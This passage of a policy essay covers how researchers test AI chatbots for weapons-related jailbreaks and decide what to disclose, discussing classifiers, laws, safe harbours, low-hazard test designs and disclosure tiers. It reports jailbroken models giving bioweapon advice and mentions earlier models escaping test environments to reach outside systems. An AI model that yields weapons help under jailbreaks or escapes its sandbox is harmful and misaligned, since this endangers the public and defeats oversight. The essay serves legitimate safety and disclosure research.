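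Those results are good, but the test was easier than real use in at least one respect. Judging from the three percentages, almost three quarters of the prompts were concerning, whereas real users ask far more harmless questions than dangerous ones. A set of 300 would therefore include only about 80 harmless prompts, and a classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 could still have a true error rate of nearly 4%. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of 100,000 harmless nuclear conversations, it would produce 1,000 false alarms, probably many more than the number of real threats.

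Anthropic did find false alarms once it began running the classifier on some of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is mildly encouraging, though their prompts were deliberately alarming and a real weapon-maker might be subtler.

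Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, raises a more basic objection, calling Anthropic's promise a magic trick and security theatre. According to the institute's summary of her view, a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

Morland's article counts against the strong version of this objection, since he worked from open sources and still produced something the government wanted to suppress. A model might do the same. But Khlaaf's doubt still holds in a weaker form, because the classifier score in Anthropic's announcement measures how well the classifier recognises nuclear weapons conversations, not whether Claude could add anything dangerous to them. Only the results of the NNSA's red teaming could settle that, and the announcement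 doesn't include them.

The arrangement lets people who know the secrets tell the developer what to look for without revealing them, and the safeguard can improve without anyone publishing a harmful answer. But it depends on continued cooperation between a company and a government. In 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, and Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department was reviewing its contracts with the company. A biological version would be harder to build because no single agency holds the important knowledge, and many more people have innocent reasons to ask about viruses than about warheads.

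### Laws that depend on intent

Two other sets of US rules can apply to weapons information, and both cover more than nuclear weapons. They differ greatly in what they require a person to intend.

| Law | What it restricts | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Communicating Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation, or reason to believe that the data will have that effect |
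| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Teaching people to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or distributing information about it | Intent that the information serve a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that a particular recipient plans to use it for one |
| Export Administration Regulations | Sending controlled goods, software or technology abroad without a required licence, or releasing technology to foreign nationals in the United States | None for a civil penalty, wilfulness for a crime |

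Congress passed section 842(p) in 1999, with a penalty of up to 20 years in prison. It covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but its intent requirement limits how far it applies to publishing jailbreaks. A researcher who posts a jailbreak as a warning, or to show off, doesn't intend an attack. She may realise that some reader has bad intentions, but the second part of the offence concerns what she knows about the person receiving the information. The statute is aimed at people who instruct terrorists, and careless publishers are left to the judgement of other researchers.

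Export controls can apply without any bad intent, but the Export Administration Regulations generally don't cover information that someone has made freely available to the public. As a result, emailing unclassified but controlled technology, such as some know-how for producing dangerous pathogens, to one foreign colleague might require a licence, while posting it publicly might not. The exception exists to protect open science, but it makes these rules a poor guide for testers, because a private email to the right person is usually safer than publication. It is doubtful whether a jailbreak prompt counts as controlled technology, since it need not contain any science.

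The government can also use export controls on the model, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026 after Amazon's researchers got past its cybersecurity safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export-control powers of its kind. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew it 18 days later in a letter that Cyber Security News (2026) quotes. The letter specifically ended the licence requirement for "deemed" exports, the regulators' term for giving a foreign national access inside the United States.

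The order restricted the product but not the report about it. This was a cybersecurity case, but a government that learned of a serious biological jailbreak could do the same without a dispute over the tester's free speech. The remedy would also be blunt, as customers of Fable 5 found.

### The bird flu papers

Biology's best-known dispute over publication began in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The teams had found that altered forms of H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as substitutes for people. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

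The board had no power to order this. The journals delayed publication, and *Science* made its cooperation conditional on the government finding a way to send the missing details to scientists who needed them, such as those watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Those scientists worked in many countries, and the government had no ready means of giving them unclassified research while keeping it from everyone else. Its long-standing policy was to classify research if national security required control and otherwise to leave fundamental research open.

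In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The advisory board then examined revised versions and reversed its position in March, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months. Fouchier had needed an export licence from the Dutch government to send his paper to *Science*, so some laws on information apply to biology too.

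Advocates of openness can fairly cite the flu case as evidence that partial publication may be unworkable, but it is weaker evidence for publishing jailbreaks. The flu details were hard to distribute safely because so many laboratories had a use for them. Only a few developers can repair a frontier model, and a tester can write to all of them in an afternoon. The journals also had to argue about redaction after the experiments' success was public, whereas a tester can decide what to leave out before announcing anything.

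Expert review does not always make these decisions easy. The board's members had relevant expertise and had read the manuscripts, but a third of those voting still opposed full publication of Fouchier's paper.

### Waiting for a countermeasure

In 2013, a journal withheld the genetic sequence of a supposedly new botulinum toxin because no treatment existed. The need for secrecy therefore ended once other scientists showed that an existing antitoxin worked.

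A tester can set a similar condition for a jailbreak technique, keeping it private until the developer has a working fix and then reconsidering whether to publish it. This rule fits the model's harmful answers less well, because they stay dangerous after the fix. For those, the equivalent of an antitoxin would be a vaccine, a treatment or some physical control, which could take years or never arrive.

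The toxin's discoverers also controlled access to the organism, so their mistake went uncorrected until other laboratories received samples. A developer that receives a jailbreak privately can test it on its own model the same day, but it is much less able to tell whether the model's answer would work in a laboratory. Secrecy could leave an error about whether the answer works uncorrected for as long as it did with the toxin.

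### A locked archive for a screening flaw

Of the three biological cases, the work on DNA-synthesis screening is the closest to a jailbreak, because it revealed a way past a safeguard. The Microsoft-led team published it in *Science* in October 2025, after the screening companies had received a patch. The team described the problem and the repair but kept some of the data and code out of the paper.

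Those materials went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, which sorts them into tiers by how hazardous they are. Researchers who want access must identify themselves and explain their purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved researchers sign an agreement on how they will use the material. The arrangement also allows for releasing material that is no longer dangerous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

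This is roughly what the journals lacked in 2012. It lets other scientists check a result without giving it to everyone, and the authors don't have to answer every request themselves. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues recommend something similar for AI laboratories, including review boards for catastrophic risks and private repositories that record when each finding arrived. A time stamp could let testers prove who found a jailbreak first without publishing it. Wasil and colleagues also stress that a laboratory can vary what it shares, with whom and when.

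Tiered access suits a set of harmful answers or test questions, which may be worth studying for years, better than it suits a live jailbreak. A developer needs the jailbreak technique immediately and might change its model within weeks, perhaps before a committee has finished checking an applicant. The screening study also had the advantage that a few software makers could protect most of the industry, although their patch still missed a small share of the redesigned sequences. For an open-weight model, an archive could protect the details of a jailbreak but couldn't ensure that people installed a patch.

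### US policy on dangerous biology

The US government issued a policy for overseeing risky life sciences research in March 2012, during the bird flu dispute, and followed it with others in 2014, 2017 and 2024. President Trump ordered a stricter one in May 2025, and that September Reason (2025) noted that the order's deadlines had passed without a result. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could have serious consequences for society. It also bans funding for life sciences research that involves countries or institutions on a government list of concern.

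Research that might fall under the ban can still be funded if an independent national panel concludes that it won't. Scientists must assess their own proposals and certify the result in writing. If funded work unexpectedly becomes dangerous, they have to stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. After a violation, an institution can lose its grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. The ban doesn't cover purely private research, and the government concedes that it would need further legislation to stop it.

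Much of this was still being set up in late 2026. The panel was due by 18 October and guidance for research institutions by 17 November, while the institutions have until mid-January 2027 to create review committees. The suspension that began with the 2025 order continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. NIH, the main federal funder of medical research, said in its July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that it was still working with other agencies on how to carry out the policy. Some infectious-disease experts also object to the policy itself, saying in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

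The policy is mainly about which experiments happen, but its definition of serious consequences includes information hazards, and scientists' risk-reduction plans can include warning a journal before they send it a manuscript. The government sets firm rules for what it funds, but its rules for publication are much softer and leave decisions about what to print largely as they were in 2012. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" examining risky manuscripts more strictly than usual.

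The policy mentions AI briefly. It applies when scientists plan to use computer-designed work to make or modify an organism, but it doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless a country or institution of concern takes part. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy doesn't ban AI in hazardous biological projects.

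The policy would therefore rarely cover someone who jailbreaks a chatbot and asks about pathogens, because there is no organism and usually no federal grant. A university team might be a partial exception, because institutions with federal life sciences funding must avoid releasing information that compromises national security. That could arguably include a chatbot transcript, but the policy has no guidance on how to decide. An independent tester also might not deal with the people who make that judgement in biology. Someone who posts a jailbreak on social media doesn't have the funders, two journals and advisory board that were there to slow Fouchier and Kawaoka down.

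## When testers decline to try, and how they test without hazardous answers

Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished their experiments before anyone asked them to withhold details. Someone testing a chatbot can decide earlier, by never asking it for weapons help. This avoids producing a dangerous answer, but it also leaves the tester with no finding to report to the developer, which they could still do if they found a jailbreak and chose not to publish it.

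The harm from not testing is hard to see. When Relman withheld the pathogen's name, readers knew that something was missing and roughly what it was. But when a researcher tests a chatbot for political bias instead of biology, nobody learns which flaw she would have found, and attackers keep looking in the meantime. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, warn that well-meaning researchers avoid investigating the weaknesses that malicious users exploit.

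### Reasons not to try

A successful test creates a hazardous document. The model could have written it before, but no copy existed. Afterwards, copies may remain in the chat history, in the developer's logs, on the tester's laptop and in its automatic backup, and anyone who gets into one of these can read the answer. Showing that a jailbreak is universal takes many questions, so the tester can end up with dozens of these documents to guard.

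Few testers can judge whether a hazardous answer is correct. A skilled jailbreaker with no training in biology learns only that the model stopped refusing, which he could see from the first lines of the reply. The rest of the reply adds danger without giving him information he can evaluate.

A tester may also learn something he would rather not know. Relman had spent a career around dangerous pathogens and was still badly shaken by what the chatbot told him. Testers can't delete what they remember, and afterwards they have to watch what they say to colleagues and journalists. Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards includes the risk that knowing too much can make someone a target. If the answer concerns nuclear weapons, the tester may hold Restricted Data without being able to tell.

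Some tests do harm directly. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks, after earlier models had escaped their test environments and gained access to systems at three organisations. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a disclose.io bulletin on policy for security researchers, outsiders who test such models with reduced safeguards must now use an environment with no internet access by default.

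Usage policies also deter testing, because a researcher whose account is suspended may lose the means to do unrelated work. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Perhaps for this reason, much of the research concentrated on Meta's open-weight Llama models, which testers could run without an account. Longpre and colleagues also thought researchers might choose milder attacks over more dangerous ones. Their evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had decided to do this research, so it can't show how many others stayed away.

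Testers probably run a higher risk of suspension when they ask about weapons, because developers watch for those questions especially closely. Anthropic's nuclear classifier flagged the company's own red teamers, and an uninvited tester's prompts would look at least as suspicious.

A developer could also sue. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Most of the examples Longpre and colleagues give are of legal action against security researchers, not people who test what chatbots say. They also mention that when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI described the newspaper's research into its model as hacking.

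Companies and governments can change their rules to reduce the legal risk and the risk that testers will lose their accounts. Rule changes wouldn't make transcripts safer to store or give testers expertise in virology, so those problems call for a different kind of test.

### Legal and technical safe harbours

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Longpre and colleagues divide it into two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue. In their model wording, it treats the research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives up claims under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waives any terms of service that would prohibit the work. Under a technical safe harbour, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise the researcher's account, and offers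 an appeal if it does. In return, the researcher reports flaws promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

These promises are worth much less if the company alone decides who acted in good faith, a right that Meta and Anthropic reserved in their policies at the time. Longpre and colleagues want good faith to be judged afterwards by the researcher's conduct, in court if necessary. Longpre and Appel suggest that a company take no legal action without evidence that the researcher broke its rules.

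Longpre and colleagues think a safe harbour would not shelter attackers, because anyone who misuses the model loses the protection. This is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the event anyway. It is less convincing for account bans in weapons testing, since an impostor would already have his answers by the time anyone reviewed his conduct. Another of their proposals suits these tests better. Universities or non-profits would vet researchers in advance and give them access through keys that the developer can trace to the institution, which would be responsible for any misuse. A talented jailbreaker without an institution would first have to find a sponsor.

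A company can't waive criminal law. The US Department of Justice announced a policy in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy is not a statute, and testing what a chatbot says may not count as security research.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after it saw an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal. In a July 2024 version of its bounty rules, OpenAI promised to protect research on "model issues" if the research followed its policy. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the standard extends existing protections for security researchers to AI. It protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have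 adopted it.

General promises of this kind are a weak basis for asking a chatbot about pathogens. OpenAI's wording protected only researchers who followed its policy, so a tester would first need to know that the policy allowed weapons questions. Negotiated agreements give much clearer permission. OpenAI gave biosecurity specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute its internal guidance on biological misuse and switched off some enforcement while they tested. Independent researchers who rely on the public policy don't get that guidance or relaxed enforcement.

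The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those that signatories must assess. Signatories also agree to give independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate legally or technically when those evaluators test and publish. Companies can normally delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer if disclosure would materially increase the risk, as it might with a biological jailbreak. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety. Companies select the evaluators using criteria they publish, so people who test uninvited can't count on the same treatment.

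### What US law leaves open

In 2024, researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 for testing AI systems. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, supported one, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The U.S. Copyright Office recommended against it, but its reasoning helps testers. Its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) concludes that, on the evidence before the office, jailbreak prompts don't appear to violate section 1201. The law protects measures that require something like a password for access. A chatbot's safeguards don't require one, since they let through a nearly infinite variety of prompts, and the system appears to process a jailbreak prompt like any other.

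The office reached the same conclusion about researchers who open new accounts after a ban, though it added that this was "not an approval" of the practice. It said the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which no copyright exemption would change.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argues that researchers threatened under section 1201 may now have grounds to call the threat bogus, but that other techniques and laws still carry risk. The Hacking Policy Council, whose work the article describes, had lobbied for this clarification.

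The U.S. Copyright Office reconsiders exemptions every three years. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* groups petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, with comments due between 7 December 2026 and 22 March 2027. The office also intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for medical device repair, so the exemption for good-faith security research should last until October 2030. In 2024, the office reasoned that people who only write jailbreak prompts don't need an exemption. If that is correct, a new exemption for AI testing would do little for them.

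The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a greater worry because courts have not settled what counts as authorised access. In July 2026, *Policy Pulse* described a pending case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over whether an AI agent may use a customer's Amazon account with the customer's permission but against Amazon's wishes. The legal scholar Orin Kerr thinks precedent doesn't clearly resolve the question. The case is relevant to testers because every safe harbour relies on the same idea of authorisation.

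British researchers have been asking for a defence under the Computer Misuse Act. As of early September 2026, a House of Lords committee had not yet considered an amendment that would only require the government to report on whether researchers need such a defence.

### When possession can be an offence

Under strict liability, a person can be convicted for the act alone, without the proof of a guilty state of mind that most serious offences require. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for child sexual abuse material in *FLARE-AI*, which presents a system for reporting AI flaws. Even possessing such an image, or submitting it as evidence that a model produced it, may be illegal. Few of the 12 reporting systems they reviewed gave any guidance on this. Their own form starts with a question about whether the flaw involves such material, real or synthetic. If it does, the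 form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

The legal reasoning extends only partly to weapons. Many people, including vaccine researchers and reactor engineers, lawfully hold information that could help someone make a weapon. The US laws described in the previous section restrict sharing such information, not keeping it, so a tester in the United States probably takes less legal risk by storing a hazardous biological answer than by emailing it to a colleague abroad.

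British law comes closer to punishing possession. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess a record of information likely to be useful to somebody preparing an act of terrorism, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the holder had a terrorist purpose. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the Act expressly recognises academic research and journalism. A university biosecurity team would probably be safe, but someone who jailbroke a chatbot out of curiosity and kept the answers would have a weaker defence.

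FLARE-AI's practical approach applies more broadly than the law. A reporting form for weapons jailbreaks could ask at the start whether the evidence contains hazardous instructions and tell the reporter to leave them out. The developer seldom needs them because it can usually reproduce the answer from the technique.

### Stand-in questions

A tester can avoid most of the hazardous text by replacing the dangerous questions with harmless or less harmful ones. For example, the tester might ask for help with fraud or forged documents, which the model should also refuse, and treat compliance as a sign that the jailbreak would work on weapons questions.

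Published research gives this some support. The Copyright Office reviewed a study that tried jailbreak prompts on 13 kinds of request, from hate speech to financial advice, and found that the researchers' techniques did not vary meaningfully with the goal. But the same technique may not succeed equally often on every topic. Developers also protect some topics much more heavily than others, as Anthropic does with its classifiers for CBRN questions.

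An example with invented figures shows how a stand-in can mislead. Suppose a tester tries a jailbreak on 200 requests for help with forging identity documents, and the chatbot refuses them all. By a standard statistical rule, he can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of such requests would get through, so he reports that the safeguards held. But suppose the same jailbreak would have got answers to 60 of 200 hazardous biology questions. His figure was right for forgery but did not apply to biology. Requests for forged documents are openly criminal and easy to recognise, while somebody planning a biological weapon can ask questions that look like ordinary science. Anthropic's classifiers let through the grant application on weakening a virus for much the same reason.

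In the second example, another jailbreak gets answers to 150 of the 200 forgery requests, and the tester warns the developer that the jailbreak would also get answers about biological weapons. The developer relies on training alone to prevent help with forgery, but it also runs a classifier on biology exchanges. The jailbreak defeats the training in both fields, and the classifier then blocks 199 of the 200 biology replies. The warning is close to a false alarm about the public product, but it is still useful because it shows the developer that the training failed.

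A developer can make both errors less likely by testing the stand-in questions against the same kind of safeguard. It could build a version of its classifier that treats cheese-making as forbidden, then invite anyone to try to get a cheese recipe from the model. Testers could publish all their results. They would learn a good deal about the classifier's design, but the real classifier might do worse because weapons work is much harder to distinguish from vaccine research than cheese is from other food.

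### Counting blocks

Testers can keep the dangerous questions but avoid reading the answers. A program sends the questions, records whether the model refused or a filter stopped the exchange, and deletes each reply unread. This suits testers who couldn't judge the answers anyway, and it works for thousands of questions. Some hazard remains, because the questions may be sensitive and the developer may store the replies in its logs.

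Counting the replies that no safeguard blocked can exaggerate the danger, because some of those replies may be wrong, vague or evasive. The count can also miss safeguards that worked. When Anthropic's classifiers pass a biology request from Claude Fable to the weaker Opus 5, a simple program would record an answer even though the safeguard had worked. A chatbot that refused every biology question would get a perfect score, so the test also needs harmless questions, like those in BioTIER.

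A total also doesn't show which layer blocked a request. For example, a count taken with GPT-6.2 Astra's full safeguards on would have missed the flaw that SecureBio found in the early version's training. The agreement with OpenAI let the AI Security Institute's testers have parts of the system switched off separately and read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, so they could find out which layer had stopped a request and sometimes why.

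### Stopping at the first evidence

A tester can also end the exchange as soon as the model begins to comply, or limit replies to a sentence or two. This produces very little hazardous text and shows that the model did not refuse at once, but not that it would have finished the answer. The model may begin to comply and then decline or become vague, or a filter that checks the answer as it is generated may stop it later. Cutting replies short therefore tends to make safeguards look weaker than they are.

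Stopping the whole test at the first success introduces another error, because it inflates the average reported success rate. Suppose a jailbreak works on 10% of questions. A tester who first succeeds on the fourth question would report 25%, and one who first succeeds on the twentieth would report 5%. Across many such testers, the reported rates would average about 26%, because early successes produce very high figures. Testers can avoid this by choosing the number of questions in advance, asking all of them, and cutting each reply short.

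### Question sets that experts keep

None of these methods shows whether the full answer would help someone make a weapon. To learn that, a qualified person has to ask real questions and read the replies. A tester without that expertise can pass the technique to a vetted group, which tries it on private questions and returns only a score. The NNSA did something similar when it checked Anthropic's nuclear classifier without revealing classified information.

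This is the most direct of the low-hazard methods, and it removes nearly all of the hazard for the original tester. The experts still have to store the answers, and more people now know the jailbreak. The score also depends on which questions the experts thought to write. They may concentrate on problems that interest specialists and overlook an elementary step at which most novices fail. A developer that repeatedly sees the same private questions may also tune its safeguards to them, even unintentionally. The score would then rise without much improvement on other questions.

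### Answers in hashed form

In *Hashmarks*, Paul Bricman (2023) proposed a way to publish a test without publishing its answers. A hash function turns any text into a string of characters that looks random. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. Experts publish their questions with the hashes of the correct answers. Anyone can then put the questions to a model, hash its replies and count the matches.

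If the correct answer to a harmless question is "mitochondrion", the hashes match only if the model writes exactly that, not "mitochondria" or "the mitochondrion". The test therefore needs short answers in a fixed format. Most of the help a model can give a novice, such as working out why an experiment failed, doesn't fit that format.

Short answers are also easier to guess. If an answer must be one of 20,000 technical terms and each guess takes a second to hash, an ordinary computer can try them all in under six hours. Requiring five such terms in the right order would make it impractical to try every combination, but a model capable of answering correctly would more often miss the exact form. Bricman considered such guessing attacks, as well as problems that arise as models become more capable.

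Anyone who runs the test can also use a match to confirm that an answer is correct. A novice with an unreliable chatbot could ask it for several answers and check them against the published hashes to find the right one, without the expert judgement he would otherwise need. The questions are public too, and they can be hazardous themselves.

The results are also ambiguous for someone testing refusals, because a failure to match can mean that the model refused, didn't know the answer, or phrased it differently. To tell these apart, the developer would have to run the same questions on a version without safeguards. If that version matched 80 answers out of 100 and the public one matched 5, the safeguards would probably account for most of the difference. An outsider with access only to the public model would see just the 5 matches and might conclude that the model knew very little.

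## Who is told what, and who decides

Even when a tester keeps every hazardous answer out of a test, several groups have good reasons to want the results. Other researchers want to check the method, customers want to know whether the product is safe, and the developer needs to know the technique to block it. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, proposed a scheme for deciding who should receive which information from tests concerning AI and biology.

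### The Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum sorts the information from a test by audience.

| Tier | Audience | What they normally receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific field, general method, methods and scores for public benchmarks, participants' background, models tested†, sample tasks†, method of analysis†, main findings†, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and trusted researchers | Full account of the feared attack†, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results†, ways the testers enhanced the model† |
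| 3 | Those who can act on it, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific vulnerabilities†, training data, private question sets |

A dagger means that the test result can change the tier. For example, if a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capability, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Some experts want more to be published when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, because the evidence should then be safer to publish and outsiders need it to check the claim.

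The Forum also reports that experts disagreed about whether testers should publish their enhancements, meaning the extra training or tools they add to get the most out of a model. Many experts wanted these published, but there was no consensus, so the Forum put them in Tier 2. As a compromise, it suggests that testers could publish the number of hours they spent or the general principle they used. Readers need some information like this because a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one.

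Under this scheme, information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create a hazard, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to publish. For software vulnerabilities, publication is the default, and a vendor that wants more time has to ask for it.

The Forum allows wider sharing of a specific vulnerability once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset time, such as 12 months. That is about eight times CERT/CC's 45 days, and sharing is optional even then, so the deadline puts little pressure on developers. The time limit also suits open-weight models poorly, because a technique that works on a downloaded copy today will still work on it in a year.

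### One invented finding

Suppose a university team tests a chatbot that is already on sale, using 200 virology questions the team has never published. The chatbot normally answers 6 of them, but with a jailbreak it answers 140. The team spends 60 hours on the work and gives the chatbot a tool for searching the scientific literature. Two virologists read some of the answers and note which would help a novice most.

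| Item | Who gets it before the fix | Who gets it after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The aim, the field and the general method | Public | Public |
| One question with the organism's name removed | Public | Public |
| The limitations, such as having only two expert readers | Public | Public |
| The 60 hours, and the fact that the chatbot could search the literature | Public | Public |
| The exact set-up of the search tool | Trusted networks | Trusted networks |
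| The rise from 6 answers to 140 | Trusted networks, without the model's name | Public |
| The virologists' notes | Trusted networks at most | Trusted networks at most |
| The full attack that the questions represent | Trusted networks, or fewer people if the attack would be very severe | The same |
| The jailbreak technique | The developer and perhaps a government agency | Possibly a wider group |
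| The other 199 questions | The developer, evaluators and security officials | The same |
| The model's name | Unclear | Public |

Some of these placements require judgement. The Forum lets a team withhold even the branch of biology if the result makes it sensitive, and accepts that evaluators may sometimes share private questions with a trusted network. Its list has no entry for the chatbot's harmful answers. The developer can reproduce those from the technique, so the team has little reason to send them to anyone.

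Before the fix, the public version would describe a test but omit the result. The omission may itself reveal the result, because if a team publishes its scores only when the safeguards hold, readers will soon infer that a missing score means they failed. The team could avoid this by publishing nothing until the developer finishes the fix, provided that the developer does finish it.

### Naming the weak model

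The Forum gives conflicting advice about naming the model. It advises testers to name a model that is already publicly available, even if this increases the hazard somewhat, because outside security experts can then help. But it also advises against publishing which model has an exploitable vulnerability if that could significantly increase biological risk. The invented chatbot is publicly available and has such a vulnerability, so both pieces of advice apply to it.

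The main argument for naming the company is that it puts pressure on the company, which may lose customers or face questions from legislators. Anonymity is also unfair to competitors, because a warning that "a leading chatbot" failed casts suspicion on all of them, including any that spent money on better safeguards.

The case against naming the vulnerable chatbot is that attackers would know which one to target, but how much this helps them depends on the technique and on their patience. Suppose exactly one of ten chatbots is weak, and an amateur needs one evening to get past its safeguards. Someone willing to try all ten would find the weak one in five or six evenings on average, so knowing the name saves him less than a week. Someone who gives up after two failures has only a 20% chance of finding it, and knowing the name raises that chance to 100%. If the jailbreak takes months of skilled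 work, the name helps neither amateur. It would save a skilled attacker a good deal of time, but he is also the most able to succeed without it.

The danger of naming a vulnerable model comes mainly from easy jailbreaks and impatient attackers. Impatient people seem unlikely to persevere through months of laboratory work, which reduces the danger. But if a jailbreak is easy and the developer is working on a fix, there is still good reason to wait a few days for it before naming the model.

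### Kimi and Cisco

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco researchers had got past the biological weapons safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) put the highest success rate, 88%, in the headline. Digital Trends' summary of the Journal's investigation describes the method only in general terms and prints no prompts or answers. It does not indicate whether Cisco had warned the developers.

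Mindgard emailed Moonshot about its Kimi models on 27 July, followed up a week later, and published on 12 September, according to bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). Mindgard named the models as Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm and warned that hackers might be able to use K2.6 to launch attacks, but withheld the essentials of the jailbreak. Moonshot eventually replied that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. Both companies could be right, because a model may refuse nearly every plain request and still comply when jailbroken.

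The warning may have come too late to protect one of the models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let people download it by 27 July, the day of Mindgard's email. The release date and the planned download date come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes that test AI. K3 Swarm presumably uses the same weights, so if Moonshot kept to its plan, people could already have had copies by the time anyone there read the email. The best time for a private warning was the 11 days before the planned download date. The two institutes also named K3 publicly, but an assessment of its cyber capabilities helps an attacker less than a report that its safeguards have failed.

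Cisco named three market leaders at once, and all three chatbots failed, so the results gave attackers little help in choosing a target. They also put less pressure on each developer than naming one company would have, because customers had no obvious alternative and each developer could point out that its rivals had failed too. Publishing a separate attack success rate for each model would show attackers which one is easiest to jailbreak and put more pressure on its developer.

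A private warning from Cisco would have mattered most if Cisco had a specific technique that the developers could block. It would have mattered less for the general weakness, because at least OpenAI reportedly knew by 2024, from internal tests, that users could persuade ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance. If so, knowing about the problem privately had not been enough to solve it two years later, which favours telling the public that it exists.

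### One publisher is enough

Mindgard could decide only for itself. If another team had found the same jailbreak and posted it, Mindgard's restraint would have protected nobody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations like this, in which each member of a group can act alone in a way that affects everybody.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Principle of Conformity" describes a group in which any member can take a step alone. Every member wants what is best for everyone and estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm, most members will probably see that, but the one who underestimates the harm the most may go ahead anyway. This is more likely in a larger group. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, by analogy with the winner's curse at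 auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever overestimated the prize the most.

Suppose N people hold a finding that is in fact too dangerous to publish, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the probability that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose ten researchers, none of them reckless or looking for fame, each have a 10% chance of mistakenly deciding to publish. The probability that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the probability that at least one publishes is about 65%. With two researchers it is 19%, and with 20 it is 88%.

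Real researchers read the same papers and ask the same advisers, so their judgments aren't independent and their mistakes tend to coincide. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, the chance of publication would be 10%, the same as for one person. The 65% figure is therefore probably too high for a close-knit group of biosecurity specialists, but closer to correct for jailbreakers around the world who have never spoken to each other.

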